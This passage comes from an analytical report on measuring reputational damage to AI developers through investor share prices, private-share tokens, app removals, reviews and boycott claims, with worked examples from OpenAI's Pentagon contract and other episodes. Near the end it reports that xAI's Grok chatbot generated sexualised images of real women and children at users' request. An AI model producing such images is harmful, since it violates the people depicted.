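The dilution formula gives the size of the effect to look for:

Expected move in the investor's stock = (stake × developer's value ÷ investor's market value) × percentage change in the developer's value

The part in brackets is the look-through exposure, the fraction of the investor's market value that comes from its stake. In its quarterly report for March 2026, Microsoft (2026) put its stake in OpenAI at approximately 27 percent. OpenAI's funding round of November 6 valued the company at $1.25 trillion before the new money, and Ehsan gives Microsoft's market value that day as $3.94 trillion:

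0.27 × $1.25 trillion ÷ $3.94 trillion = 8.6 percent

A scandal that cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, or $125 billion, should therefore lower Microsoft's share price by 0.86 percent. Microsoft's shares fell further, by 0.99 percent, on the day of the funding round. Ehsan points out that the round can't have caused that fall, because the news came out around the close of trading.

Suppose Microsoft's daily abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 1.5 percent, which is plausible for a very large technology company. The minimum detectable loss over three days is then 7.3 percent of Microsoft's value. Dividing by Microsoft's exposure to OpenAI gives a loss of 85 percent of OpenAI's value, so a study of Microsoft's stock would usually miss a scandal that halved OpenAI's value.

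Microsoft's real exposure may be even lower. OpenAI issued about a seventh of its shares in the round that closed on March 31. If Microsoft's 27 percent doesn't yet reflect those shares, and Microsoft bought few of them, its stake is nearer 23 percent and its exposure 7.3 percent.

A longer event window makes it harder to isolate reputational cost in an investor's share price. *Microsoft's wild ride* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Microsoft gained about $1.4 trillion in market value between late June and mid-October, helped by 43 percent growth at Azure, its cloud business. That gain exceeds OpenAI's total value, and the period includes both training pauses.

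Microsoft's accounts cannot replace its share price as a measure of damage to OpenAI's reputation. Microsoft records its OpenAI income according to what it would receive if OpenAI distributed its net assets at book value, which does not include customers' trust. At the end of March, Microsoft recorded all its equity-method investments, including OpenAI, at $11.1 billion, although its OpenAI stake alone was worth about $230 billion at that month's valuation.

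### SoftBank as a more sensitive proxy

SoftBank is much smaller than Microsoft, so OpenAI matters far more to its share price. SoftBank shares traded at $16.90 on November 25, according to Morningstar's *SoftBank Group Shares Tumble to Lowest in Over a Year* (2026), and roughly 5.7 billion shares were outstanding at the start of the year. If that count was unchanged in November, the company was worth about $96 billion. Its 13 percent stake in OpenAI was worth $162.5 billion at the November valuation, which puts its look-through exposure at 169 percent of its market value.

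An exposure can exceed 100 percent because SoftBank has large debts and the stock market often values it at less than its assets minus those debts. Taken literally, the formula predicts that a 10 percent loss at OpenAI would cut SoftBank's share price by 17 percent. But the two prices are almost three weeks apart, and investors may have lowered their valuation of OpenAI in between. *OpenAI Is SoftBank’s Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?* (Singh, 2026) reports that SoftBank valued its own holding at $99.6 billion at the end of September, before it bought another $10 billion of shares. Adding that purchase at cost gives an exposure of 114 percent.

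If SoftBank's daily abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 4 percent, the minimum detectable loss over three days is 19 percent of SoftBank's value, which is equivalent to between 11 and 17 percent of OpenAI's value. This is far smaller than the 85 percent minimum using Microsoft's shares and slightly smaller than the 18 percent minimum using ten private trades.

SoftBank's stock is usually more volatile than that when AI is in the news, though. It fell by as much as 16.58 percent on November 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *SoftBank Shares Tumble* (2026), and was down 15 percent on November 25. Under the formula, the second fall would imply a loss of 9 to 13 percent at OpenAI. But Kioxia and Tokyo Electron, two Japanese chip companies, each lost 14 percent that day, and Morningstar links SoftBank's fall to Anthropic's weak listing and a drop in Arm, SoftBank's chip-design subsidiary.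 Almost all of the 15 percent can be explained without anything specific to OpenAI.

SoftBank's share price may also fall disproportionately after a large loss at OpenAI. SoftBank has borrowed $10 billion under an agreement tied to the value of its OpenAI shares. Singh explains that the shares are not themselves pledged, but that a significant fall in their value can oblige the borrower to put up more cash or repay the loan. OpenAI has agreed to rent data centres in Texas and Ohio that SoftBank is backing, one of them for 20 years. A small scandal might cost SoftBank only its share of OpenAI's loss, while a large one might also force it to find cash and make investors doubt OpenAI as a tenant. The formula would then overstate OpenAI's loss, because it uses the same multiplier for losses of every size.

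### When bad news for the developer helps the investor

Microsoft is also OpenAI's supplier and competitor. As a supplier, it received $10 billion from OpenAI in the quarter that ended on September 30, about 11 percent of Microsoft's revenue, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). If customers left OpenAI, it would need less computing power from Microsoft, and Microsoft's shares would fall by more than the formula predicts.

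Microsoft competes with OpenAI and could gain some of the customers OpenAI loses. Deutscher cites annualized revenue of $50 billion for OpenAI, so a valuation of $1.25 trillion is $25 for each dollar of yearly sales. Microsoft's 27 percent share of that is $6.75. Microsoft's own market value is about $10.80 for each dollar of its yearly sales. If investors value lost and gained sales at these average rates, Microsoft's shareholders break even when the company captures about 62 cents of every dollar of sales that OpenAI loses. If Microsoft captures more than that, a scandal at OpenAI would raise its share price. OpenAI would also pay Microsoft less, which raises the break-even point.

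A leak of business customers' data from OpenAI might come close to that case, since many of those customers already buy software from Microsoft. A scandal over the behavior of OpenAI's models would be different if Microsoft's own products ran on the same models, but Microsoft has been becoming less dependent on them. *Microsoft’s AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI’s* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that he told staff in October that the company had trained a model that outperformed OpenAI's with a quarter of the computing power. Microsoft's stock barely moved in response.

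Amazon's share price is even harder to interpret, because the company has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. When a customer switches from one to the other in protest, Amazon loses on one stake and gains on the other.

News about Microsoft's stake in OpenAI tends to arrive with other news. On October 28, 2025, OpenAI completed the restructuring that gave Microsoft its 27 percent stake, and PYMNTS's *Microsoft’s AI Bet Keeps Paying Off Across Cloud, Copilot and Code* credits the deal with pushing Microsoft's market value above $4 trillion. The next day the shares fell almost 4 percent in late trading, which SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft’s stock falls on AI spending concerns* (2025) connects with both new disclosures about OpenAI and plans for higher capital spending. Four percent of $4 trillion is $160 billion, more than the $135 billion the whole stake was worth at OpenAI's valuation that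 month, so investors cannot have been reacting to the value of the stake alone.

### Three episodes from 2023 and 2024

Three well-known episodes show how hard it is to connect a parent's or investor's share price with lost trust in a developer. The table shows each share's return minus the return on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. This adjustment assumes that the share normally moves one for one with the market. Alphabet's figures are for its class A shares.

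| Date | News | Share return | S&P 500 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov. 17, 2023 | OpenAI dismisses Sam Altman | Microsoft −1.68% | +0.13% | −1.81% |
| Nov. 20, 2023 | Microsoft offers Altman a job | Microsoft +2.05% | +0.74% | +1.31% |
| Nov. 21, 2023 | Talks on his return continue | Microsoft −1.16% | −0.20% | −0.96% |
| Nov. 22, 2023 | Altman's return announced | Microsoft +1.28% | +0.41% | +0.87% |
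| Feb. 8, 2023 | Press reports Bard's error | Alphabet −7.68% | −1.11% | −6.57% |
| Feb. 9, 2023 | No comparable news | Alphabet −4.39% | −0.88% | −3.51% |
| Feb. 26, 2024 | Gemini controversy continues | Alphabet −4.44% | −0.38% | −4.06% |

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, the chief executive, on a Friday afternoon about half an hour before US markets closed. It said he had not been consistently candid with it, so this was a crisis of trust. Microsoft lost about $50 billion in market value that day, after adjusting for the market's overall movement. At the time, press reports put Microsoft's claim on OpenAI's profits at 49 percent and OpenAI's value in a planned share sale at $86 billion, which would make the stake worth about $42 billion. Microsoft's shareholders thus lost more than the entire stake was worth. Investors may also have worried about Microsoft's own AI products, which ran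 on OpenAI's models. Some of the fall may have been unrelated to OpenAI, since most of the trading day was over when the news broke.

By Monday OpenAI's position was much worse. Microsoft had announced that it would hire Altman, and most of OpenAI's staff were threatening to follow him. Microsoft's shares nonetheless closed at a record high. The most likely reason is that investors expected Microsoft to get the people and the technology whether or not OpenAI survived, an extreme case of the competitor effect. Using Microsoft's share price as a proxy would therefore have wrongly shown OpenAI's position improving that day.

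Over the four days, the differences add up to −0.6 percent, which is far too small to distinguish from zero. This result does not rule out harm to OpenAI from the crisis. The planned share sale, which went ahead in early 2024 at a reported valuation of at least $80 billion, is better evidence that investors kept their confidence in the company, although Altman had returned by then.

Alphabet's fall in February 2023 was too large to be noise. Google had just announced Bard, its answer to ChatGPT, and an advertisement showed the chatbot wrongly crediting the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. When the press reported the error on February 8, Alphabet lost about $90 billion after adjusting for the market. (The figure of $100 billion in many headlines included the market's own fall.)

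But other events may have contributed to the fall. Microsoft had presented a version of its Bing search engine with OpenAI's technology on February 7, and on February 8 Google held an event in Paris that offered few new details about its own plans. Alphabet had also beaten the market by 3.3 percentage points on February 7, so part of the fall may have reversed that gain. Even if the error in the advertisement caused the whole fall, investors may have been judging the product's quality and concluded that Google's technology was behind. The public could not yet use Bard, so Google had hardly any Bard users whose trust it could lose.

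The February 2024 episode comes closer to reputational cost. Google's Gemini model had produced historically inaccurate images, such as racially diverse soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms, and critics accused the company of building political bias into its products. A company that sells search results has reason to fear that accusation. Google faced no fine, so there were few direct costs to subtract.

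The estimated loss, however, depends on the date chosen for the event. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people on February 22. Alphabet's shares rose about 1 percent that day, when the market rose 2 percent, and hardly moved the day after. The large fall came on Monday, February 26. A three-day event window around the pause would show almost no effect, while a window around that Monday would show a loss of about $70 billion. Investors may have needed the weekend to consider what the affair meant for search, which several analysts discussed publicly. But a researcher who picks the date after seeing the price chart can find a large loss near almost any scandal.

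Investors' worries about Google's place in AI also eased quickly. On March 18 Alphabet's shares rose 4.6 percent after a report that Apple was discussing putting Gemini into the iPhone. Apple's interest three weeks after the earlier fall suggests that the pictures hadn't badly damaged trust in Gemini, though it doesn't prove that the fall was a mistake.

### News about the whole industry

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower and more closely monitored AI development. Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him in public. When markets opened on Monday, September 14, AI-related shares fell around the world. Sunil (2026), in *AI stocks fall after CEOs unite behind calls for slowdown*, lists the following moves, some of them from early trading:

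| Company | Business | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | Investor in OpenAI | 10% |
| Nokia | Network equipment | About 8% |
| Infineon | Chips | More than 7% |
| Micron | Memory chips | About 7% |
| SK Hynix | Memory chips | More than 6% |
| Intel | Chips | 6% |
| ASML | Chip-making machines | More than 5% |
| Samsung Electronics | Memory chips and devices | More than 4% |
| Nvidia | AI chips | More than 3% |

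A study that used SoftBank as a proxy for OpenAI and a broad stock index as its benchmark would record a large loss. Yet nobody had accused OpenAI of anything new that weekend, and Altman had just promised to admit independent evaluators, which might increase trust in the company. Investors feared that an industry-wide slowdown would reduce demand for chips and data centres. Nokia's business, for example, depends on continued network construction rather than on trust in OpenAI.

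Damage to a single developer should produce a different pattern. Its investors would lose money, but chip makers would lose little, because customers who moved to a rival would still need computing power. Investors in the rival might gain. The simplest way to look for this pattern is to use other AI stocks as the benchmark. The eight companies other than SoftBank fell by about 6 percent on average, which leaves 4 points of SoftBank's fall unexplained. If SoftBank normally moves 1.5 times as much as these stocks, because of its debts and its concentration in AI, only about 1 point is left. With a standard deviation of 4 percent a day, neither figure is evidence of a separate loss at OpenAI.

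A benchmark of AI stocks can remove too much, though. Suppose a scandal at one developer makes strict regulation more likely, so that other AI stocks fall by 3 percent while shares of the developer's investor fall by 5 percent. The comparison then shows a loss of only 2 percent, although the scandal caused all 5. Whether the other 3 points count as reputational cost depends on why investors sold, which share prices don't show. Under the definition used here, income lost to a new regulation is a legal cost, but business lost because customers distrust every developer is a reputational cost.

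### Listed funds that hold private shares

Some funds listed on stock exchanges own shares in private companies. Most are closed-end funds, which issue a fixed number of shares and don't have to buy them back, so investors who want to leave must sell to another buyer at whatever price the two agree on. The fund's net asset value, the worth of its holdings minus its debts, only loosely limits that price. Ordinary exchange-traded funds stay close to their net asset value because large traders can exchange fund shares for the underlying assets. Such exchanges are seldom possible with private shares because the developer would have to approve the transfer.

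Destiny Tech100, a closed-end fund with stakes in SpaceX, OpenAI and other private companies, listed in New York in March 2024 with holdings worth about $5 per fund share. The fund's shares reached about $100 within two weeks, and by June they had lost more than four-fifths of that. No private company in the portfolio had changed in value by nearly as much. Buyers were paying for scarce access to famous companies, and the price they would pay for it changed from day to day.

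For an event study, the premium over net asset value is a second source of movement:

Fund price = net asset value per share × (1 + premium)

Suppose a fund has a fifth of its assets in OpenAI and trades at a 100 percent premium to its net asset value. If the premium falls to 80 percent, the fund's price drops by 10 percent even though the value of its holdings hasn't changed. If the premium stayed at 100 percent, OpenAI would have to lose half its value to cause the same drop.

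A fund's premium over its net asset value sometimes reflects new information about a developer. The net asset value may rest on a funding round from months earlier, so a rising premium can mean that buyers know the developer is worth more than the fund's valuation implies. A premium that shrinks after a scandal could therefore be the first visible sign of a reputational loss, but it could equally mean that buyers have found a cheaper way to invest in the same company. Comparing several funds helps a little. If those with large OpenAI holdings fall by more than similar funds without any, a general drop in demand for private shares is a less likely cause. However, few funds are similar enough for this comparison, and a typical holding in any one developer is small.

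### Tokens and the warnings of May 2026

Tokens tied to private shares trade at all hours, including weekends, so their prices could in principle have shown what investors thought of OpenAI from Altman's dismissal on Friday until the market opened on Monday. A token is an entry on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger, and its issuer usually promises that it tracks the value of shares held by a special-purpose vehicle. The buyer doesn't own those shares and is not on the developer's list of shareholders. ThePrint's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI’s latest warnings sent shockwaves* (2026) explains that many of these vehicles own only stakes in other vehicles, and that a token is worthless unless every vehicle in the chain has valid title to what it holds.

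On May 11, 2026, Anthropic warned that any transfer of its stock, or of an interest in its stock, without the board's approval "is void and will not be recognized on our books and records". It added that it did not permit special-purpose vehicles to acquire its shares. OpenAI then said that nobody could transfer its equity, directly or indirectly, without its written consent.

ThePrint cites figures from the cryptocurrency exchange KuCoin showing that the Anthropic token on the PreStocks platform fell 20.62 percent, to as low as $1,000, and the OpenAI token fell 26.82 percent, to $1,440.

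An event study that used these tokens as proxies for the two companies would show each losing more than a fifth of its value in one of the worst weeks in its history, although neither company had suffered a scandal or lost a customer. The warnings changed buyers' opinion of the tokens. Suppose a token is worth the share price multiplied by the probability that the claim on the share is valid. If the share price stays the same, a fall of 20.62 percent means the probability fell by the same proportion, for example from 90 to 71 percent. Properly approved shares might have become more valuable, because the warnings made them scarcer.

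The token prices were also strangely high. If one token stood for one share and OpenAI had 807 million shares, as estimated from its March funding round, $1,440 a token implies a company worth $1.16 trillion. That is 36 percent above the valuation investors paid in March, even though the token had crashed and the legal claim was in doubt. Before the crash, the premium was about 86 percent. A buyer who paid that much could lose a quarter of her money as the premium shrank, even if no one thought less of OpenAI.

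Comparing two tokens from the same platform removes some of this noise, since a general fear about legal claims should affect both. In May, OpenAI's token fell 6 points further than Anthropic's, although there was no scandal at OpenAI that month. The gap may have come from differences in the wording of the warnings, in the chains of vehicles behind the tokens, or in the size of the premiums buyers had been paying. The same differences could produce a 6-point gap after a real scandal, which could be mistaken for a reputational loss.

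## App removals, downloads and ratings

App data are a more direct measure of reputational cost than share prices and tokens because they show what some of a developer's customers did, rather than what investors expect them to do. After OpenAI signed a contract with the US military in late February 2026, the most widely quoted sign of lost trust was a 295 percent rise in US removals of the ChatGPT app in a day. The figure came from Sensor Tower, which sells estimates of app use.

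### How outsiders estimate installs and removals

OpenAI can count many of its app's uninstalls because Google gives every developer a report on its app's installs, uninstalls and ratings. Outsiders have to estimate downloads because the app stores don't publish the numbers, as acknowledged by AppTweak, which sells its own estimates.

Appalize's *App Download and Revenue Estimation* describes the two main methods of estimating downloads. One uses a curve to convert an app's chart position into downloads. If tenth place usually means 50,000 downloads a day and twentieth place 30,000, an app in fifteenth place probably has about 40,000. The other tracks the phone use of a group of people, called a panel, and scales the results up to the whole population. Sensor Tower's panelists supply data in exchange for using the company's apps, according to its *Responsibly Sourced Data*.

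The curve can't be used to estimate removals, because no store publishes a chart of deleted apps. AppsFlyer's *App uninstall report* (2025) left out iPhones because removals have been hard to track on them since iOS 15, a 2021 version of Apple's operating system. MWM, another analytics company, explains that an accurate count requires silent notifications, which a developer sends to find out whether its app is still on the phone, and that no public dataset includes the results.

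Chance probably accounts for little of the 295 percent increase. If a panel included 200,000 American ChatGPT users and 0.3 percent of them removed the app on a normal day, that would be 600 removals, and random variation would typically change that number by about 4 percent. Bias is a bigger concern. A panel that always misses 20 percent of removals still gives the right percentage change, but people who trade their data for a free app may care less about surveillance than other ChatGPT users do, and their removals would then understate a protest about it. Sensor Tower describes its estimates as useful for "directional analysis", and they are more reliable for the direction of a change than for its size.

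Chart rank is easier to observe, but it only compares apps' recent popularity. An app can reach first place because its own downloads rose or because a rival's fell. ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people had already installed, could drop to second place without losing users. The top-ranked app may not have the most downloads overall, either. Apptopia (2026), a competitor of Sensor Tower, estimated that ChatGPT still had more US downloads than Claude on the Saturday when Claude first topped Apple's US chart. Android downloads, which Apple's chart leaves out, could explain the difference.

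### OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon

The dispute began with Anthropic, whose Claude models the US military already used on classified networks. The Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, demanded the right to use them for any lawful purpose. On Thursday, February 26, Anthropic's chief executive refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), insisting on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On Friday, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk.

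Hours later, Altman announced that OpenAI had reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. He had publicly supported Anthropic's position, and many OpenAI employees had signed a letter backing it. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI sweeps in to ink deal with Pentagon*, noted that OpenAI had accepted the "any lawful purpose" language but also said the agreement contained Anthropic's two limits. It was unclear how both could be true.

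OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published on Saturday, quoted part of the contract, which barred the military from using the models to independently direct autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy ...". This limit went no further than existing rules. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to those rules as they stand today, and that it would run the models in the cloud with its own safeguards so that it could check how the military used them. The Intercept (2026) objected that the public had no proof.

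On Monday, March 2, OpenAI added wording that ruled out intentional surveillance of Americans. Altman wrote that the company shouldn't have rushed and that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*. Anthropic received its formal designation on March 4. Amodei (2026) said in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation applied only to customers' use of Claude in their contracts with the department.

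OpenAI's case comes unusually close to isolating the effect of reputation. The company faced no fine and had no product to repair, so any customers who left over the contract did so because they thought less of it. The effect is harder to isolate for Anthropic, which lost government business under an order, gained users and changed its safety policy in the same week.

### The first weekend

*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports Sensor Tower's estimates for the United States, each as a change from the day before.

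| | Friday, Feb. 27 | Saturday, Feb. 28 | Sunday, March 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT removals | – | +295% | – |
| ChatGPT downloads | +14% | −13% | −5% |
| ChatGPT daily users | – | −13% | −5% |
| ChatGPT one-star reviews | – | +775% | +100% |
| Claude downloads | +37% | +51% | – |
| Claude daily users | +12% | +5% | +8% |

A rise of 295 percent means that Saturday had 3.95 times as many removals as Friday. Lee adds that from Saturday to Tuesday, removals averaged 200 percent above their level in the previous 30 days, or three times the normal rate. The excess over those four days therefore equals eight normal days of removals. That would be 160,000 removals if Americans normally removed ChatGPT 20,000 times a day, or 800,000 if they normally removed it 100,000 times a day. Lee doesn't give the normal number, so readers can't work out from either percentage how many users ChatGPT lost.

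The two percentages suggest that the protest peaked on Saturday, though removals stayed high afterwards. If Friday was a normal day, Saturday accounted for 3.95 of the twelve normal days' worth of removals, which leaves an average of 2.7 for each of the next three days.

Lee also writes that ChatGPT had "averaged a 9% DoD uninstall rate" over the previous 30 days, where DoD means day over day. This is more likely the average daily change in the number of removals than the share of users removing the app each day. Lee gives a matching figure of 2 percent for downloads and calls it an increase, and if 9 percent of users removed the app every day, only 6 percent would still have it after a month. An average change of +9 percent need not mean that removals were growing, and may only reflect erratic daily numbers. For example, if removals alternate between 100 and 150 a day, the changes are +50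 and −33 percent, which average +8 percent although removals don't rise in the long run.

Saturday's 13 percent drop in downloads only returned them to about Thursday's level. With Thursday's downloads set at 100, Friday's were 114, Saturday's 99 and Sunday's 94. (Invezz's *ChatGPT uninstalls surge as OpenAI defence deal fuels app backlash* misreported the weekend's falls of 13 and 5 percent as falls "to 13%" and "to 5%".) Daily users fell because many people use ChatGPT for work and February 28 was a Saturday. Lee puts that fall at only 2 percent compared with the previous week.

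Google's Gemini is a rough comparison because it had no part in the dispute. Its US downloads rose 9 percent at about the time ChatGPT's fell 13 percent, so a difference-in-differences estimate would put the effect on ChatGPT at −22 percentage points. That probably overstates the effect, because some people who rejected ChatGPT presumably installed Gemini instead, and the calculation counts them both as a loss for ChatGPT and as a gain for Gemini.

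Removals are therefore the strongest sign of a reaction in the phone data. The usual churn among new users can't explain the increase. AppsFlyer found that most removals happen on the first day after installation, so Friday's extra downloads would have led to some extra removals on Saturday, but 14 percent more new users should produce at most about 14 percent more removals.

The United States also began its strikes on Iran that Saturday. The war may have amplified the reputational damage by making people angrier about a military contract. A researcher can't tell how many people would have removed ChatGPT if the contract had come in a quieter week.

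### Claude's rise to first place

Claude's gains are weaker evidence of distrust in OpenAI than they appear. Its downloads rose 37 percent on Friday, but OpenAI announced its contract only late that day, so most of that rise must have come from Anthropic's refusal and the publicity around it, including the president's attacks. Over Friday and Saturday together, downloads slightly more than doubled, based on Sensor Tower's figures.

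Other companies' estimates differ. Appfigures, quoted by Invezz, put Saturday's growth at 88 percent rather than 51 and estimated that Claude overtook ChatGPT in US downloads that day. Apptopia still had ChatGPT ahead on both Saturday and Sunday, and Lee says Claude overtook it on Monday. The firms may well disagree more about removals, because they can't check those against the charts as they can downloads.

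Most of Claude's rise in the app rankings happened before the contract. Lee puts it in 124th place on Apple's US chart on January 28 and more than 20 places below the top on February 22, so it had already gained about 100 places. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, dates the rise to Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, which mocked OpenAI for putting ads in ChatGPT. He reports that Claude had been 42nd before the ads and in the top ten ever since. That conflicts with Lee's ranking for February 22 unless they used different charts, but in both accounts Claude was rising weeks before the dispute peaked.

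### Average ratings and new reviews

New reviews reflect current opinion better than an app's average rating, which includes years of old reviews. Lee reports more than 5,000 one-star reviews of ChatGPT on Monday, March 2, up 480 percent from Sunday. The daily changes imply about 860 on Sunday, 430 on Saturday and 50 on Friday. The much-quoted 775 percent rise on Saturday was therefore about 380 additional reviews, in a country where tens of millions of people use the app.

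Users left about 6,300 one-star reviews over the three days. If ChatGPT had 5 million ratings averaging 4.8 stars, these would lower the average by 0.005 stars, too little for users to notice. Apple also lets developers reset the average when they release a new version. So a stable average after a scandal is not evidence that users are content.

The number of new reviews responds quickly to events, but a small group can control it. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* mentions a Reddit post about the contract, headed "Cancel and Delete ChatGPT!!!", that received 30,000 upvotes. A sixth of the people who upvoted it could have written all of Monday's one-star reviews. The count would be the same whether organised reviewers were upset loyal customers or people who had never paid for ChatGPT.

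Five-star reviews are harder for protesters to influence, because a campaign can't stop contented users from praising an app. These reviews fell by half over the weekend and by another 42 percent on Monday. Some users who would have praised the app may have changed their minds, or may have used it less at the weekend. Lower weekend use doesn't explain the Monday fall well, so the decline is modest evidence that opinion shifted beyond the campaigners.

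### Usage in the following months

Sensor Tower's later figures show that removals stayed high for weeks. Huang (2026), in *State of AI 2026*, reports that weekly removals peaked on March 9–15 at roughly 200 percent above average, about the same rate as in the first four days. Some users may have taken time to export their chats and try Claude before they left. Futurism cites Sensor Tower figures showing that removals were up 413 percent year over year in March and 132 percent in April.

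These year-on-year figures need adjusting for user growth, because an app with more users has more people who can remove it. ChatGPT's monthly app users grew 62 percent in a year, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Hits 1 Billion App Users As AI Trust Concerns Persist*. If that worldwide rate applies to the removals data, removals per user were about 3.2 times the previous year's level in March and 1.4 times in April, so most of the excess had gone within two months.

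Apptopia's data on shares of US daily chatbot users let readers compare ChatGPT's losses with its earlier trend. The 2025 figure comes from Alberto's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, and the April figures come from Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026).

| Month | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 57% | – |
| January 2026 | 45.3% | 1.5% |
| February 2026 | 42% | Nearly 4% |
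| March 2026 | 38.7% | About 10% (calculated) |
| April 2026 | 38.1% | 13.1% |

ChatGPT's share fell by 3.3 points in February, almost all of it before the contract, then by 3.3 points in March and only 0.6 in April. From August to February it had fallen by an average of 2.5 points a month. Two more months at that pace would have brought it to 37 percent, so it ended April slightly above its trend.

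Extending ChatGPT's earlier decline in a straight line gives only a crude counterfactual. The decline might have slowed in spring without the contract, in which case the contract did drive users away. February is also an imperfect baseline, since the boycott campaign and the Super Bowl advertisements had already begun. Still, attributing ChatGPT's whole loss of share in March to the contract requires explaining why it lost just as much in February.

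An app's share can also fall because the market grows. Apptopia estimates that total daily use fell 1.5 percent from March to April but was still 3.8 percent above February's level. Together with the shares, this implies that ChatGPT had about 3 percent fewer US daily users in March than in February, and about 6 percent fewer in April. Claude gained about four times as many users as ChatGPT lost, so most of Claude's new users must have come from elsewhere or kept using ChatGPT as well.

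Data on individual users suggest that people who try a second chatbot have not necessarily stopped trusting the first. ICTbusiness' *ChatGPT Reaches 1 Billion Monthly Users in Record Time* reports a Sensor Tower finding that Americans who had ChatGPT and installed Claude in early 2026 used ChatGPT just 5 percent less a month later.

ChatGPT's US downloads per day fell by about 2 percent from February to March. Total US downloads rose 8 percent, according to Apptopia (2026), but March has three more days than February. Huang reports that ChatGPT passed one billion monthly app users worldwide in May. A total that large could easily hide the loss of American users who left in protest, and it doesn't measure how many users OpenAI would have had without the contract.

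### Boycott pledges and actual departures

The QuitGPT campaign began in January 2026, when its organisers objected to a large political donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a group supporting Trump. In February, before the contract, TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reported that more than 17,000 people had signed pledges to cancel. That month the campaign claimed 700,000 participants on its website, according to Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral*. The claimed total reached 1.5 million by March 1, 2.5 million later that week and 4 million in June.

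These totals count much more than departures. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* explains that the 2.5 million included people who had cancelled, pledged to stop using the app or merely shared news of their boycott. By June, according to Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*, the count also drew on app usage data, so it can't independently confirm those data.

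Sensor Tower's four days of excess removals would equal QuitGPT's 2.5 million people only if Americans normally removed ChatGPT more than 300,000 times a day. The comparison is loose, because QuitGPT counted people in all countries and over a longer period, but it shows how much the number of excess removals depends on the missing figure for normal daily removals.

The organisers' claims about cancellations vary widely too. In March, MediaPost's *#QuitGPT Is A Real Protest* quoted their website's figure of 1.5 million cancelled paid subscriptions. Later, in the interview *Raving Against the Machine*, the organisers estimated that they had directly caused over 200,000 cancellations among 4.5 million participants. They also said that removals had risen almost 600 percent after the contract, twice Sensor Tower's figure for the first day.

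The organisers put the damage to OpenAI at $1.5 billion of market value. OpenAI has no market price, so they must have calculated this figure. At $20 a month, 200,000 subscriptions bring in $48 million a year, which means the organisers valued each dollar of yearly revenue at about $31. That is close to the ratio of OpenAI's $852 billion valuation to its 2026 revenue target of about $30 billion. The method is reasonable if the cancellations are real and permanent, but even then the loss is less than 0.2 percent of OpenAI's valuation.

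OpenAI loses even less revenue from removals, because most users don't pay. Alberto counts roughly 50 million paying subscribers among 900 million weekly users, or 5.6 percent. Suppose 1,000 extra people remove the app, 300 reinstall it within a few weeks, and 5.6 percent of the other 700 had been paying $20 a month. OpenAI would then lose 39 subscriptions, or about $780 a month. At that rate, 800,000 extra removals would cost it $7.5 million a year.

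The true loss could be several times higher if protesters were more likely than other users to pay. That is plausible for those who switched to Claude, since *Three Bets on AI's Future* (Charles River Associates, 2026) reports that Claude's use is concentrated where people are most willing to pay. The loss could also be lower, since removing an app doesn't cancel a subscription and people can keep using ChatGPT in a browser. Losing free users also costs OpenAI some revenue now that it shows advertisements.

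### Grok's growth during the image scandal

Two months before the Pentagon contract, a scandal at xAI coincided with a rise in downloads. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its Grok chatbot to undress women and children in real photographs. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) estimated in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok had publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. Authorities in Europe and India announced investigations, and three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their stores.

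Meanwhile, Grok rose from 44th place on Apple's chart the day after Christmas to 4th, and from 62nd to 13th on Google Play, according to Molla's *Grok has been climbing Apple and Google's app store rankings*. Its daily downloads from January 1 to 19 were 72 percent higher than on the same days in December, according to ForkLog. No analytics company appears to have published a count of Grok's one-star reviews like the one for ChatGPT, so it is unclear whether its ratings reflected disapproval.

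Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026) cites Apptopia figures showing that Grok's US share rose from 14 percent in December to 17.8 percent in January. The article's January shares for ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok add up to 100 percent, so they seem to exclude all other chatbots. Kantrowitz (2026), who first reported the data, gives Grok 15.2 percent of daily chatbot app users that month. Grok gained users on either measure, but Apptopia found in April that only Gemini and Claude had grown consistently during 2026.

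News of the scandal probably increased Grok's downloads by advertising what it could do. Some people presumably installed it to make such images, and others out of curiosity. An analyst quoted by Reuters thought promotion on X was the biggest reason for the growth. X had added Grok to its navigation bar and bundled it with some paid subscriptions. These causes could hide a loss of trust among people who would otherwise have installed Grok, so it would be a mistake to infer from an event study of downloads that the scandal had improved xAI's reputation.

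Grok's case also fits the British finding that companies lose little when they harm outsiders. The victims were mostly women whose photographs other people had uploaded, and many of the people outraged had probably never used Grok, so they had no app to remove. The Pentagon contract fits less well, since OpenAI's users reacted to a threat to the public. But ChatGPT users could imagine the government reading their own chats, and they could easily switch to a rival that had just refused similar terms.

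### What surveys of trust add

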